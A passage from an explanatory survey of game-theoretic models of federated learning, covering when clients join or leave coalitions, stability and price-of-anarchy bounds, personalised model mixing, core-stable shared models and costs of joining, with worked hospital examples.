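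There is only one federation, and each client either joins it or trains alone. If Ω is the set of clients that join and |Ω| is their number, the costs are:

cost of joining = a/(|Ω|n) + |μᵢ − average mean of the clients in Ω|

cost of staying out = a/n

The constant a depends on the learning problem. The first term of the joining cost acts like variance, since it shrinks as the participants' combined data grow, and the second acts like bias. Yi and colleagues take these costs from bounds on the performance of federated learning, so the costs are less exact than Donahue and Kleinberg's errors. It helps to think of μᵢ as a known characteristic of the data, such as the average age of a hospital's patients. If it were the quantity the model is meant to estimate, a client that knew it would not need to train.

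### Why the participants are neighbours

Yi and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no client gains by changing its own decision. They show that when clients are ordered by their means, the participants in any equilibrium are consecutive.

Suppose that clients 3 and 7 take part but client 5 does not. Client 5's mean lies between theirs, so it is no further from the group's average than the more distant of the two. The more distant client chooses to take part, so its error is at most a/n, and the group's current model would fit client 5 at least as well. By joining, client 5 would also add data and pull the average towards its own mean, which would bring its error strictly below a/n. It would therefore want to join, so a group that leaves out a client between two members cannot be an equilibrium.

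The size of the group follows from the clients at its edges. In a group of k neighbours, the outermost members are (k − 1)Δ/2 from the average. They stay if

a/(kn) + (k − 1)Δ/2 ≤ a/n, which simplifies to k ≤ 2a/(nΔ).

The nearest client outside would be kΔ/2 from the average after joining, and it stays out if

a/((k + 1)n) + kΔ/2 ≥ a/n, which simplifies to k ≥ 2a/(nΔ) − 1.

For spacings Δ between 2a/(mn) and a/n, the equilibrium size k* is thus a whole number between 2a/(nΔ) − 1 and 2a/(nΔ). If the spacing is smaller, all m clients join. If it is larger, even two neighbours are too far apart to work together, so k* is 1 and each client trains alone.

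Yi and colleagues plot this relation for 25 clients with n = 100 and a = 790. A client on its own then has a cost of 7.9. If the spacing is 3, 2a/(nΔ) is about 5.3, so the group has five members. The middle one has a cost of 1.58, its neighbours 4.58 and the outermost two 7.58. A sixth client would have a cost of 8.82 if it joined, so it stays out.

| Spacing Δ | Clients that join (k*) | Cost of the middle member | Cost of the outermost members |
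|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25 | 0.32 | 7.52 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.53 | 7.53 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.58 | 7.58 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.63 | 7.63 |
| 8 | 1 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

The outermost members gain very little in every row, since the group grows until clients at its edge are almost indifferent to joining. Members near the middle get most of the benefit. More data per client makes the group smaller. With 200 samples each and a spacing of 3, the group has two members.

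The formula gives the size of the group but not its position. Any five neighbouring clients can form the group, so there are 21 possible groups, from clients 1 to 5 up to clients 21 to 25. The clients that stay out are far from the group's average, but they need not be unusual among all clients. If clients 1 to 5 form the group, client 13 stays out, although it is the most typical client.

In practice, the clients left out could start their own federation. If the 25 clients formed five groups of five neighbours, the same costs suggest that no client would gain by moving to the next group, where it would be the sixth member and have a cost of 8.82. The partition is therefore Nash stable, but it is not core stable. Clients 5 and 6, at the edges of adjacent groups, have a cost of 7.58 each, and both could reduce it to 5.45 by leaving their groups and training as a pair.

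### The equilibrium in which nobody joins

Every client training alone is also always an equilibrium. A client that joined an empty federation would get a model trained only on its own data, so its cost would stay at a/n. No client therefore gains by joining first, even if the clients are so similar that all 25 would benefit from training together.

This equilibrium is fragile because it depends on clients being indifferent and acting one at a time. With a spacing of 3, any two neighbours that joined at the same time would each reduce their cost from 7.9 to 5.45. A coordinator could break the equilibrium by recruiting two similar clients before opening the federation to others. Clients cannot get stuck this way in Donahue and Kleinberg's game when all of them are below the threshold, because a client that trains alone can always approach another directly.

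*Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* (2023) models clients' expectations about who will take part, and the game is in equilibrium when those expectations turn out to be correct. When clients have equal sample sizes, only the number of participants matters, and the process always converges to such an equilibrium. Every client wants to estimate the mean of the whole population, not its own mean, so a larger group is always more accurate for everyone. If clients stay out of this game, bias is therefore not the cause.

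### Reacting to the previous round

To reach a particular equilibrium in one step, clients would have to know each other's means and agree on one of the 21 groups. Yi and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and study what happens if clients decide again each round whether to take part, with much less information. After each round, the coordinator announces how many clients took part and the average of their means. Each client works out what its cost would have been if it alone had decided differently, and switches if that cost would have been lower. All clients do this at the same time.

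A client outside the federation therefore joins if its mean is less than a/n from the announced average. A participant leaves if its distance from the average is more than (a/n) × (1 − 1/|Ω|), so this threshold rises with the size of the group. The number of participants doesn't affect whether a newcomer joins, because a smaller group offers less data but a newcomer also pulls its average further towards itself, and the two effects cancel out.

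The example with 25 clients and a spacing of 3 shows how this works from different starting points:

- If only client 13 takes part at first, clients 11, 12, 14 and 15 are close enough to join in the next round. The group then has five members and nobody moves again.
- If clients 1 and 25 take part, their average equals client 13's mean. Both leave because the shared model suits neither of them, and clients 11 to 15 replace them.
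- If clients 12 and 13 take part, clients 10, 11, 14 and 15 join. Six is one too many, so clients 10 and 15 both leave. With four members, there is room for one more, but both come back at once. The group then alternates between six and four members indefinitely.

Yi and colleagues prove that if at least one client participates at the start, the process either reaches an equilibrium or alternates around one, staying within one client of the equilibrium group. The proof assumes that k* is odd and has only one possible value. If no clients participate at the start, none join later.

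The alternation arises because clients 10 and 15 respond to the same announcement at the same time. If the coordinator let them decide one after the other, the first to return would fill the fifth place and the second would stay out. Yi and colleagues prefer simultaneous decisions because they need no scheduling and should converge faster. In a federation of hospitals, having a coordinator ask members in turn seems a modest requirement, and retraining with a different membership every round would be expensive.

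### Who stays out in each game

In Donahue and Kleinberg's game, clients with a lot of data are the first to want to leave a coalition. In Yi and colleagues' game, the clients that stay out are those whose data differ from the group's. The results differ mainly because of what clients know about themselves. Donahue and Kleinberg's clients don't know where their true values lie, so only their sample sizes distinguish them. Yi and colleagues' clients know where theirs lie, and they all have the same number of samples, so data quantity has no effect.

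Changing the assumptions in either model confirms this. Three hospitals with 5 records each all want to train together because none knows how far its true average is from the overall average. If each knew its true average, any hospital more than 1.6 days from the overall average would stay out of Donahue and Kleinberg's game as well.

Conversely, suppose that one of the five participants in Yi and colleagues' example has 300 samples and the average is weighted by samples. Its cost alone is now 2.63. If it is next to the middle of the group, its cost in the group is 3.27, so it leaves, although it would have stayed with 100 samples. If it is exactly in the middle, its cost in the group is 1.13, so it stays, however good its own model is.

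Real organisations fall somewhere between the two assumptions. A client with a lot of data has a better idea of its position and a better local model, so large, atypical clients are the most likely to stay out. A small atypical client may well join a federation that doesn't suit it, because it can't tell, or because its own model would be even worse.

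## Theory: how self-chosen groups compare with the best grouping

A hospital that stays out of a federation may do better for its own patients but leave patients elsewhere with a worse model. The overall harm depends on how the errors are added up. Donahue and Kleinberg weight each client's error by its number of samples, so every data point counts equally. Most federated learning systems already minimise this total. It also suits hospitals, where each sample is a patient and society presumably cares more about patients than about institutions.

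With their error formula, the total for a coalition that holds N samples simplifies to

total cost = μe + σ² × (N − Σnᵢ²/N)

The first term adds μe once per coalition, whatever its size. The second term measures bias, which is zero for a client that trains alone. Merging two coalitions therefore removes one μe and adds some bias, and the best partition balances the two. For hospitals A and B together, the total is 10 + (10 − 50/10) = 15. C alone adds 10, which gives the 25 found earlier.

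Other weightings are reasonable. Donahue and Kleinberg suggest counting every client equally when the clients are phones, since each phone belongs to one person. One could also give more weight to clients with high errors, for fairness. The choice can change which partition is best, as the example with 1, 8 and 15 samples shows below. The results in the next few subsections apply only to weighting by samples, and Donahue and Kleinberg note that any other weighting would need new proofs. They also caution that "optimal" is a technical term here, and that an optimal partition may distribute errors unfairly.

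### Why neither extreme is safe

The simplest policies are to let every client train alone or to put everyone together. Either can be far more costly than the best partition. With M clients of n samples each, the totals are:

- everyone alone: μe × M
- everyone together: μe + σ² × n × (M − 1)

With the usual parameters (μe = 10, σ² = 1) and 100 clients holding one record each, the total error, weighted by each client's number of records, is 1,000 if the clients train alone and 109 if they all train together. With 1,000 records each, the total is still 1,000 if they train alone, but 99,010 if they train together.

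As the number of clients grows, the gap in error between training alone and training together approaches the ratio between the threshold, μe/σ², and the clients' size. Clients a thousandth the size of the threshold could therefore have almost a thousand times as much error as necessary if they train alone, and clients a thousand times the size of the threshold could have almost a thousand times as much as necessary if they train together. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that either policy can increase error by an arbitrarily large factor.

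However, neither of these high-loss arrangements is stable, because clients far below the threshold gain by joining one another and clients far above it gain by leaving. The loss from stable partitions can therefore be bounded even though the loss from a fixed policy is not.

### Finding the best partition

Donahue and Kleinberg show that a short procedure always finds a best partition without checking them all:

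1. Start with every client training alone.
2. Group the clients in ascending order of size, starting with the smallest.
3. Stop when the next client would have a higher error in the group than alone. That client and all larger ones train alone.

Hospitals A and B, with 5 records each, join together. Hospital C, with 25 records, would do slightly worse with them than alone, so the procedure stops. With twenty clients, the procedure needs at most 19 comparisons.

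The procedure works because a client that trains alone gains by joining a coalition exactly when its joining lowers the total. Suppose that a client with n samples considers a coalition that holds m samples, and let a again be the members' average size, weighted by samples. If it joins, the total changes by

−μe + σ² × n × (m + a) / (n + m)

This is negative under the same condition that makes the client itself better off, n × (m + a)/(n + m) < μe/σ².

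A client's selfish choice about whether to join a coalition is always also the better choice for the total, even though joining changes the model of everyone already in it. The newcomer receives a share m/(n + m) of the change in the total, and the existing members together receive the remaining n/(n + m). Both shares have the same sign, so if the newcomer gains, the existing members gain as a group, though individual members may still lose. If the client with 15 samples joined those with 1 and 8, the total would rise by 0.139, of which the newcomer would bear 0.052 and the other two 0.087 between them. But the one-sample client would gain 0.855, while the client with 8 samples would lose 0.941.

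The ascending order follows from the same formula. Admitting a client reduces total error by μe whatever its size, but the bias it adds increases with its size, so admitting the smallest candidate always gives the lowest total error.

Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the procedure's partition is best by transforming an arbitrary partition into it without ever raising the total. First, clients that would rather train alone leave their coalitions, starting with the largest. The remaining coalitions then merge two at a time, and after each merger the largest members leave if they would now do better alone. A separate lemma shows that each merger and the departures that follow it, taken together, never raise the total. Once only one coalition is left, larger members swap places with smaller clients that train alone, and a last round of joining and leaving determines the membership.

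It follows that there is always a best partition with only one coalition of two or more clients, while everyone else trains alone. Splitting clients into several clusters can't improve on this because clients in this model know only each other's sizes, which gives no basis for grouping those with similar data. Donahue and Kleinberg point out that practical clustering methods often assume more information, such as the distribution of the data at each location.

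### A best partition that does not last

The lemma covers moves between training alone and joining a coalition, but not moves from one coalition to another, where the client also leaves partners behind. In Donahue and Kleinberg's example with 1, 8 and 15 samples, such a move breaks up the best partition.

| Who trains together | Total weighted by samples | Sum with clients weighted equally | Who would break it up |
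|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 11.92 | The client with 1 sample, by joining either of the others |
| 8 with 15 | 30.435 | 11.96 | Either member, by training alone |
| All three | 21.917 | 3.76 | The clients with 8 and 15, by training alone |
| 1 with 15 | 21.875 | 4.27 | Nobody |
| 1 with 8 | 21.778 | 4.49 | The client with 1 sample, by moving to the client with 15 |

The procedure groups the clients with 1 and 8 samples and leaves the largest alone, for a total of 21.778. But the smallest client prefers to join the largest, as the previous section showed, which leaves the client with 8 samples to train alone. Weighted by samples, the smallest and largest clients together gain 0.82 from this change, and the client with 8 samples loses 0.91.

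Since the resulting partition is the only individually stable one, the price of anarchy is 21.875/21.778, about 1.0045. The price of stability is the same because a coordinator has no better stable partition to propose. Self-interest in this example mostly moves error from some clients to others. Compared with the best partition, total error is only about 0.45% higher, but the client left behind has an error 10% higher.

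With equal weights, the best partition is the grand coalition, because it helps the one-sample client most and that client has by far the highest error. The total error of the stable partition is then about 13% higher. Selfish decisions also no longer always lower the total, since the client with 8 samples would leave the grand coalition to reduce its error from 1.253 to 1.25, although this would raise the total from 3.76 to 4.27.

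### Why the loss cannot exceed a factor of nine

The price of anarchy is 1 when every client holds at least μe/σ² samples. Clients with more than μe/σ² samples train alone, and those with exactly that many are indifferent between training alone and grouping with each other, so every stable partition is optimal.

When no client holds more than μe/σ² samples, the grand coalition is both core stable and the best grouping, so the price of stability under core stability is 1. A worse partition may also be stable.

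Donahue and Kleinberg prove that, whatever the clients' sizes, the total error of an individually stable partition is at most nine times the lowest possible total. Their proof compares the highest error a client could have in a stable partition with the lowest it could have in any partition.

A client's error in a self-chosen group is at most its local error, μe/n, because otherwise it would leave and train alone. The lowest error it can reach depends on its size. Its best partners are many clients with one sample each, whose differences largely cancel out. If the client holds less than about half the threshold, adding more such partners always helps, and its error approaches σ² without falling below it. If it holds more, too many partners would outweigh its own data, and its error never falls below half the local error.

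Suppose that the threshold is 90 samples, with μe = 90 and σ² = 1. The cases are then:

| Client's samples | Highest error in a stable partition | Lowest error in any partition | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 or more | 90/n | 45/n | 2 |
| 10 to 45 | 90/n | 1 | 9, for a client with 10 |
| Fewer than 10, partners hold 30 or more | 7.25 | 1 | 7.25 |
| Fewer than 10, partners hold fewer than 30 | 90/n | 1 | Up to 90 |

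In the third case, the coalition has enough data to keep the variance below 3, and the bias is at most 2, so the error is below 5. Donahue and Kleinberg use the looser bound of 7.25, which is enough for their purpose.

The last case needs a different argument, based on stability, because a client with a single sample has an error of 90 alone but might have an error close to 1 in a good group. Clients with at most 30 samples, a third of the threshold, always accept one another. If there were two groups of the kind in the last row, some client would want to move and its new partners would accept it, so a stable partition can contain only one such group. That group holds fewer than 40 samples and adds at most 130 to the total, which the proof rounds up to 135.

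It remains to show that this extra 135 doesn't push the ratio above 9. If some client elsewhere holds more than 30 samples, it adds at most 90 to the total in the stable partition and at least 30 in the best one. Adding the extra 135 gives at most 225 against at least 30, so the ratio is at most 7.5. If no client holds more than 30 samples, the only stable partition is the grand coalition, which is also the best, so the ratio is 1.

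### The gap between 1.0045 and 9

The example's price of anarchy, 1.0045, is far below the proven limit of 9. At 1.0045, a coordinator can safely let clients choose their groups, but a price of 9 might make a federation pointless. Nobody appears to have published a tighter limit or a worse example for this game since 2021, and Hasan still cited the limit of 9 in July 2026. The formulas can, however, narrow the gap somewhat from both sides.

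The ratio is worse in another example, which again has μe = 10 and σ² = 1, with ten clients that hold 1,000 samples each and 90 that hold one sample each. Each large client trains with nine small ones, for a total of 279.1. In the best partition, the 90 small clients train together and each large client trains alone, for a total of 199, so the ratio is 1.40.

The high-error partition is nevertheless individually stable. A small client has an error of 1.99 in its group and would have 10 alone. Its error would be very slightly lower in another group, but the large client there would refuse it, since a tenth small partner would make the large client worse off than training alone. The difference is tiny for the large client, whose error is about 0.01 either way. If all 90 small clients left and formed their own group, each could have an error of 1.1, but individual stability considers only one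 client moving at a time.

With a higher threshold and more groups of this kind, the ratio approaches 1.5. The partition is not core stable, so a coordinator could break it up by proposing that the small clients move together.

The limit of nine looks loose. It comes from clients with a ninth of the threshold that train alone in the stable partition and have ideal partners in the best one. But two such clients would gain by pairing up, so at most one of them can be alone. Dividing the clients differently gives a lower limit from the same lemmas. With a threshold of 90, any client with 18 or more samples has a ratio of at most 5, and so does any smaller client whose partners hold at least 30 samples. The rest form a single group with fewer than 48 samples, which adds less than 138 to the total. The best partition's total is at least 90, because every coalition adds μe to it. The overall ratio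 is therefore at most 5 + 138/90, or about 6.5.

The worst case in this model thus lies between 1.5 and 6.5, a wide range. Donahue and Kleinberg have published some of the code they used to check conjectures, so a computer search for worse examples with a moderate number of clients seems feasible. Until someone narrows the range, the theory supports the claim that self-interest can't ruin a federation completely, but not that the harm it does is negligible.

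### A game in which the equilibrium is also the best outcome

Yi and colleagues reach a more favourable result for the game in which clients know their own means and choose between one federation and training alone. They add up the costs of all clients. Every client has the same number of samples, so weighting by samples makes no difference. If k of the m clients take part, the total is

total cost = (m + 1 − k) × a/n + the sum of the participants' distances from their average

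Each participant after the first saves a/n, because the group pays that cost only once. For a given k, neighbouring clients have the smallest distances. Their sum is (k² − 1)Δ/4 if k is odd and k²Δ/4 if k is even. In the example with 25 clients, a/n = 7.9 and a spacing of 3, the totals are:

| Participants | Saving compared with training alone | Sum of distances | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 197.5 |
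| 3 | 15.8 | 6 | 187.7 |
| 4 | 23.7 | 12 | 185.8 |
| 5 | 31.6 | 18 | 183.9 |
| 6 | 39.5 | 27 | 185 |
| 7 | 47.4 | 36 | 186.1 |
| 25 | 189.6 | 468 | 475.9 |

The total cost is lowest with five participants, which is also the equilibrium size. Yi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a set of participants minimises the total cost if and only if it is an equilibrium in which some clients take part.

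The reason is that the next client gains from joining exactly when its joining lowers the total. If an odd number k of neighbours take part, adding the next one saves a/n and increases the sum of distances by (k + 1)Δ/2. The client itself also gains exactly when (k + 1)Δ/2 is below a/n.

If k is even, the sum of distances rises by only kΔ/2, while the client's own condition stays the same. A client may then stay out even though joining would lower the total cost. For example, with a spacing of 3.9, the equilibrium has four participants and a total cost of 189.4, but five participants would bring the total to 189.3. Yi and colleagues therefore assume that the equilibrium size is odd and unique. The assumption matters little, at least in this example, where the two totals differ by only 0.1.

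The other conditions matter more. The theorem leaves out the equilibrium in which nobody joins, which costs 197.5 here, 7% more than the best outcome. When the clients are more alike, this equilibrium is much worse relative to the best outcome. With a spacing of 0.6, the best outcome is for all 25 clients to join, at a total cost of 101.5, about half the cost when nobody joins. With no differences between clients, the cost of nobody joining is 25 times the lowest possible. The theorem thus shows that the price of stability is 1, but the price of anarchy can be as high as the number of clients.

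The means must also be evenly spaced. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that this might influence the result and leave the question open, but a small example shows that it does. Suppose that three clients share one mean and ten others share another, 100 units away, with a/n still at 7.9. If the three take part, none of the ten will join them, because the shared model is far from their own data, and the total is 86.9. If the ten take part instead, the three stay out and the total is 31.6. Both outcomes are equilibria, but the first total is 2.75 times the second. A federation that begins with an unrepresentative minority can therefore keep the majority out. When clients are evenly spaced, the total is the same whichever neighbours start.

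### What changes when more than one federation can form

The game allows only one federation, so with 25 clients and a spacing of 3, the best outcome leaves 20 clients training alone. The five groups of five neighbours described in the previous section would have a total cost of 129.5, which is 30% lower than in that outcome.

Smaller groups are better still. The cost per client is 5.18 in a group of five (25.9 in total) and 4.63 in a group of three (13.9 in total). The lowest total cost for groups of neighbours is 117.2, with seven groups of three and one of four. The best outcome with one federation has a total cost 57% higher. The theorem therefore compares the equilibrium with the best result that a single federation can achieve, which may be far from the best the clients can achieve.

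Several partitions are stable when clients can move freely between federations:

| Partition | Total cost | Can one client gain by moving? | Can several gain by leaving together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven groups of three and one of four | 117.2 | No | Yes |
| Five groups of five | 129.5 | No | Yes |
| Eleven pairs and one group of three | 133.8 | No | No |

The equilibrium in which nobody joins disappears, since any client can now approach a neighbour directly.

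The partition with the lowest total cost is not stable when clients can move together. Where two groups of three meet, the two clients at the boundary each have a cost of 5.63 and could reduce it to 5.45 by forming a pair. The clients they leave behind lose much more than the pair gains. For example, the cost of a middle member left with one partner rises from 2.63 to 5.45. A partition into pairs is stable against all such moves, because every group has an edge and a client there has a cost of at least 5.45. Its total cost is 14% higher than that of the best partition.

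Joint moves would therefore lower the total in the example with ten large clients, because the small clients that leave together cause the large ones almost no loss. They would raise it here, because clients at the edges of groups leave behind the middle members, who benefit most from the group. So letting clients leave in groups does not always fix inefficient coalitions. A coordinator that wants the groups of three to last would need some way to compensate their outer members.

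### Losses that come from other choices

In both games, clients decide only whom to train with. When they also decide how much to contribute, self-interest can lead to much worse outcomes. For example, *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows that if contributing samples is costly, an equilibrium can have an arbitrarily higher cost than the best outcome.

*Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of letting clients choose whether to join from the effect of letting them choose how much to contribute. Each client in the model holds one data point and decides whether to join a single coalition that estimates an average. A client that joins also chooses how much noise to add to its data point. More noise protects the client's privacy better but makes the shared estimate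 less accurate for everyone.

When clients choose both whether to join and how much noise to add, the best stable coalition is much worse than what a central planner could achieve, over a wide range of privacy costs. If a coordinator sets one noise level for everyone and clients choose only whether to join, the result is within a constant factor of the planner's. Bassily and colleagues conclude that the inefficiency comes mainly from letting clients choose their noise rather than from letting them stay out.

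They illustrate this with a coalition of three identical clients. Each client bears the full privacy cost of adding less noise but considers only its own third of the benefit, so all three add too much noise. The total cost is 6.72, compared with 5.95 if a planner sets the noise. The example holds the coalition fixed, but the coalition would not form under either arrangement because each client's cost outside it would be only 1.

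The model has no bias, since all clients want to estimate the same average. It can't show that free participation is harmless when clients' data differ. Also, a grouping within a constant factor of the best could still be substantially worse. But the model suggests that a coordinator worried about selfish behaviour should regulate what members contribute before restricting their right to leave.

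## Theory: personalised models, a different shared model, and payments

In the games so far, clients that join a coalition must use the shared model as it is, and those that dislike it can only leave. The guarantee that self-chosen groups have at most nine times the lowest possible total error applies to this setting. A coordinator can also let each client adjust the shared model to its own data, train the shared model differently, or pay clients to take part. Which of these works depends on why clients stay out.

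### Mixing the shared model with a local one

Donahue and Kleinberg call the simplest kind of personalisation coarse-grained federation. The coalition still trains one shared model, but each client picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and uses

personalised model = w × local model + (1 − w) × shared model

The client's expected error is then

error = μe/N + w² × V + (1 − w)² × B

B is the bias of the shared model for this client. V is μe/n − μe/N, the variance that the client would save by using the shared model instead of its own.

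At w = 1, the client uses only its local model. Moving to w = 0.99 saves about 2% of V and adds only 0.01% of B. However large the bias, a small enough step away from the local model reduces variance by more than it adds bias. So joining any coalition beats training alone if the client uses its best weight, B/(B + V), as Donahue and Kleinberg prove.

For hospital C, with 25 records, B and V are almost equal in the grand coalition (0.122 and 0.114), so it does best by giving its own model 52% of the weight. Its error falls to 0.345, compared with 0.4 alone and 0.41 with the plain shared model. Hospitals A and B each have an error of 1.01, compared with their previous best of 1.5 as a pair. All three now prefer the grand coalition to any smaller group.

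When clients mix the shared model with their local models and all have the same number of samples, the grand coalition is the only core stable partition, whatever that number is. Three hospitals with 25 records each would refuse to use a plain shared model, because its error would be 0.8, compared with 0.4 for a model trained alone. Mixing the two lowers each hospital's error to 0.32.

The formula also shows how much a client can gain. With the best weight, it simplifies to

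error = μe / (n + e), where e = μe / (σ² + T)

T is the expected squared distance between the other members' combined estimate and the average over all possible clients. Joining reduces a client's error as much as e additional samples of its own would. Since T can't be negative, e is at most the noise-to-bias ratio μe/σ², so the ratio now limits the benefit of joining instead of setting a threshold for it. In the hospital example, even a federation with thousands of members helps a hospital no more than ten extra records would. Ten records would cut the error of a hospital with 5 records by two thirds, but the error of a hospital with 300 by only 3%.

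### Small clients that still break away

No client wants to leave such a federation on its own, but several may want to leave together. Donahue and Kleinberg give an example with three hospitals that hold 30 records each and one that holds 300. All four hold more than the threshold of ten records, so with a plain shared model each would train alone.

| Arrangement | Error with 30 records | Error with 300 records |
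|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 0.333 | 0.0333 |
| All four, plain shared model | 1.48 | 0.0966 |
| Three small hospitals together, mixing | 0.278 | 0.0333 |
| All four, mixing | 0.280 | 0.0326 |
| All four, each weighting every model separately | 0.269 | 0.0326 |

With mixing, the small hospitals do slightly better as a trio than with everyone, so the grand coalition is not core stable. The large hospital would prefer them to stay.

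The large hospital's 300 records make the shared model less useful to the small hospitals. A small hospital already has a fair estimate of its own average, and it needs the others' records to learn what a typical hospital looks like, so that it can correct its estimate in that direction. The large hospital's average is very precise, but it is only one example of a hospital. In the grand coalition, it supplies 300 of the 360 records that a small hospital gets from others, so it dominates the shared model. T is 0.74 there, compared with 0.67 in the trio, and joining is worth 5.8 records instead of 6. By the same formulas, the small hospitals would welcome the fourth hospital if it had fewer than 210 records.

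For clients of two sizes, Donahue and Kleinberg give a simple rule for finding a stable partition. If the small clients do at least as well by themselves as with everyone, the small clients form one coalition and the large ones another. Otherwise, everyone trains together. No group can leave the resulting partition in a way that helps one of its members without harming another. This is stronger than the individual stability they prove for a plain shared model.

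### Weighting every client's model separately

In fine-grained federation, each client combines the local models of all members with whatever weights suit it best. Let Vᵢ = σ² + μe/nᵢ, which is the expected squared distance between client i's estimate and the average over all possible clients. Let S be the sum of 1/Vᵢ over all members except client j. Client j's best weights are

weight on its own model = (1 + σ² × S) / (1 + Vⱼ × S)

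weight on client k's model = (1/Vₖ) × (μe/nⱼ) / (1 + Vⱼ × S)

In the example, a small hospital gives 81% of the weight to its own model, 7.5% to the large hospital's and 5.8% to each of the other two. With coarse-grained mixing, it has to give 13% to the large hospital and only 1.3% to each of the others, because the shared model fixes their proportions. The freedom to choose reduces its error to 0.269, below the 0.278 of the trio. The large hospital's error stays at 0.0326, since its three partners are the same size and the shared model already weights them equally. (Donahue and Kleinberg's table has 0.0325, but their formula gives the same value in both cases.)

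The grand coalition is now best for every client. A client could always ignore a member by setting that member's weight to zero, so a larger coalition can't hurt it. The best weights are never zero, so each additional member helps. The grand coalition is therefore the only core stable partition, whatever the clients' sizes.

### What the coordinator has to know and reveal

Taken literally, fine-grained federation needs a separate combination of the local models for each client. The coordinator either computes all the combinations or sends every local model to every member. Sharing the models this way can weaken the privacy that federation is meant to protect, because a hospital's local model, for example, can reveal something about its patients. If the coordinator computes the combinations, it has to see each local model, so it can't use secure aggregation, a type of protocol that shows it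 only the sum of the clients' models.

In this setting, however, the formula allows a much simpler scheme. Every client weights the others in the same proportions, 1/Vₖ. The coordinator can therefore build a single shared model with those weights instead of sample counts, and each client can mix it with its local model using

w = n / (n + μe/σ²)

A hospital with 30 records would give its own model 75% of the weight, and one with 300 records would give it 97%. Statisticians call this kind of correction towards a common average shrinkage. The errors are the same as with separately chosen weights, so the advantage of fine-grained federation here comes entirely from a shared model in which the largest client counts for less. Clients can scale their own models before sending them, so secure aggregation remains possible.

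The scheme requires the sample counts, μe and σ², and a federation with few members can't estimate σ² well. But the weights need not be exact, because by the error formula a client still gains if it gives the other members less than twice the best weight. In the trio, the best total weight on the other two hospitals is one sixth, so a total weight below a third beats training alone.

The gain is also an average over hospitals' positions, so a hospital in the trio that uses the best weight still loses if its true average is more than about 1.7 days from the overall one. If the true averages follow a bell curve, this applies to about one hospital in twelve. The formulas don't cover neural networks, so experiments would have to show whether mixing works as well for them.

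### A shared model that groups have less reason to reject

A federation may want one model for everyone, for example because it has to validate and maintain each model it uses, but it can still choose which one. Federated averaging aims for the lowest total error. *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes a model that no group of clients strongly objects to.

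They measure a client's utility uᵢ(θ) under a model θ as a ceiling minus the client's expected loss. The ceiling is slightly above the highest loss that any model could give that client. With n clients, a model θ is core stable if there is no other model θ′ and no group S such that

(|S|/n) × uᵢ(θ′) ≥ uᵢ(θ) for every client i in S, with strict inequality for at least one

The factor |S|/n makes this definition much weaker than the core stability of partitions. Half of the clients have a valid objection only if another model would at least double the utility of each. A single client among ten would need a model that gave it at least ten times its current utility. The definition therefore guarantees each client only 1/n of its best possible utility. Hospital C would leave a plain federation to reduce its error from 0.41 to 0.40, but it has no valid objection here, because with any realistic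 ceiling that reduction would not come close to tripling its utility.

Ray Chaudhury and colleagues show that the factor is unavoidable in general. If n clients need completely different models and any compromise model divides a total utility of 1 among them, at least one client gets at most 1/n, although its own ideal model would give it 1. The definition is strict in one respect, because it compares θ with every possible model, including those the group could not train from its own data.

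Whether a group has a valid objection can depend on the ceiling. In an example from the paper, clients 1 and 2 each have a loss of 1 under the first model and 10 under the second. Client 3 has very poor data and a huge loss under both models, though its loss is a tenth lower under the second. Federated averaging chooses the second model because its total loss is lower. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues argue that clients 1 and 2 have good reason to reject it. By their definition, the objection is valid only if the ceiling for those two clients is below 28. With a ceiling of 100, their utilities would be 99 under the first model and 90 under the second. Switching to the first model would then raise their utility by only 10%, and a group of two out of three needs a 50% gain.

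### When such a model exists and how to compute it

A core-stable model exists if utilities change continuously with the model's parameters and if, for any weighting of the clients, the set of models with the highest weighted utility is convex (any mixture of two such models is also in the set). The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some model θ itself maximises the sum over clients of uᵢ(d)/uᵢ(θ) among all models d. At d = θ, each term is 1, so the maximum is n. If a group S had a valid objection to θ, its alternative model would give each member a ratio of at least n/|S|, and at least one member a higher ratio. The sum would then exceed n, contradicting the maximum of n.

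When the loss is convex, as in linear and logistic regression, the model that maximises the product of the clients' utilities is core stable. The training method, CoreFed, resembles federated averaging, except that the coordinator divides each client's update by the client's current utility, so clients with low utility count for more. A variant also weights clients, for example by their number of samples. With these weights, a hospital with 300 of 390 records would have a valid objection if another model increased its utility by 30%.

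The guarantee is weaker for neural networks. It covers only models within a certain distance of the trained one, and a group needs an even larger gain for its objection to be valid. A group that trained its own network from scratch could easily end up outside that distance.

Ray Chaudhury and colleagues compared CoreFed with federated averaging on census records, handwritten digits and small photographs, mostly with three clients that held different mixes of labels. With a larger network on the photographs, switching from federated averaging to CoreFed raised the worst-off client's utility from 0.25 to 1.63 and lowered the other two clients' utilities from 3.25 to 3.17 and from 3.46 to 3.32. In a test with ten clients, six gained and four lost, and average utility rose from 2.52 to 2.55.

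This takes little extra effort and helps a client for which a shared model performs poorly. But they compared it only with the federated averaging model, not with local models or models trained for subsets of the clients, so the results don't show whether any client would do better by leaving. The two clients that lost utility in the first test may have had more reason to leave than before.

### When joining has a cost

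With well-chosen personalised models, every client gains something from joining, but the gain may be small. A hospital with 300 records gains only as much as it would from seven more, and may well decide that this is not worth the legal work, computing and privacy risk. Hu and colleagues study such refusals in *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game*. In their game, all clients estimate the same population average, so only the burden of joining can deter them.

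If K clients with n samples each take part, the error of the shared estimate is 1/K of the error of a local one. The gain from joining is therefore

gain = (K − 1)/K × (μe/n + σ²)

(The paper's formula has a sign error. This one follows from the paper's expressions for the two errors.) Each client joins if the gain with the number of participants it expects is at least its own cost. Clients then see how many joined and update their expectation.

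Suppose ten hospitals have 5 records each, with the usual parameters, so μe/n + σ² is 3. The cost of joining, in the same units as the error, is 1.7 for two hospitals, 2.1 for three, 2.3 for three and 2.8 for the last two.

| Expected participants | Gain from joining | Hospitals willing to join |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 5 |
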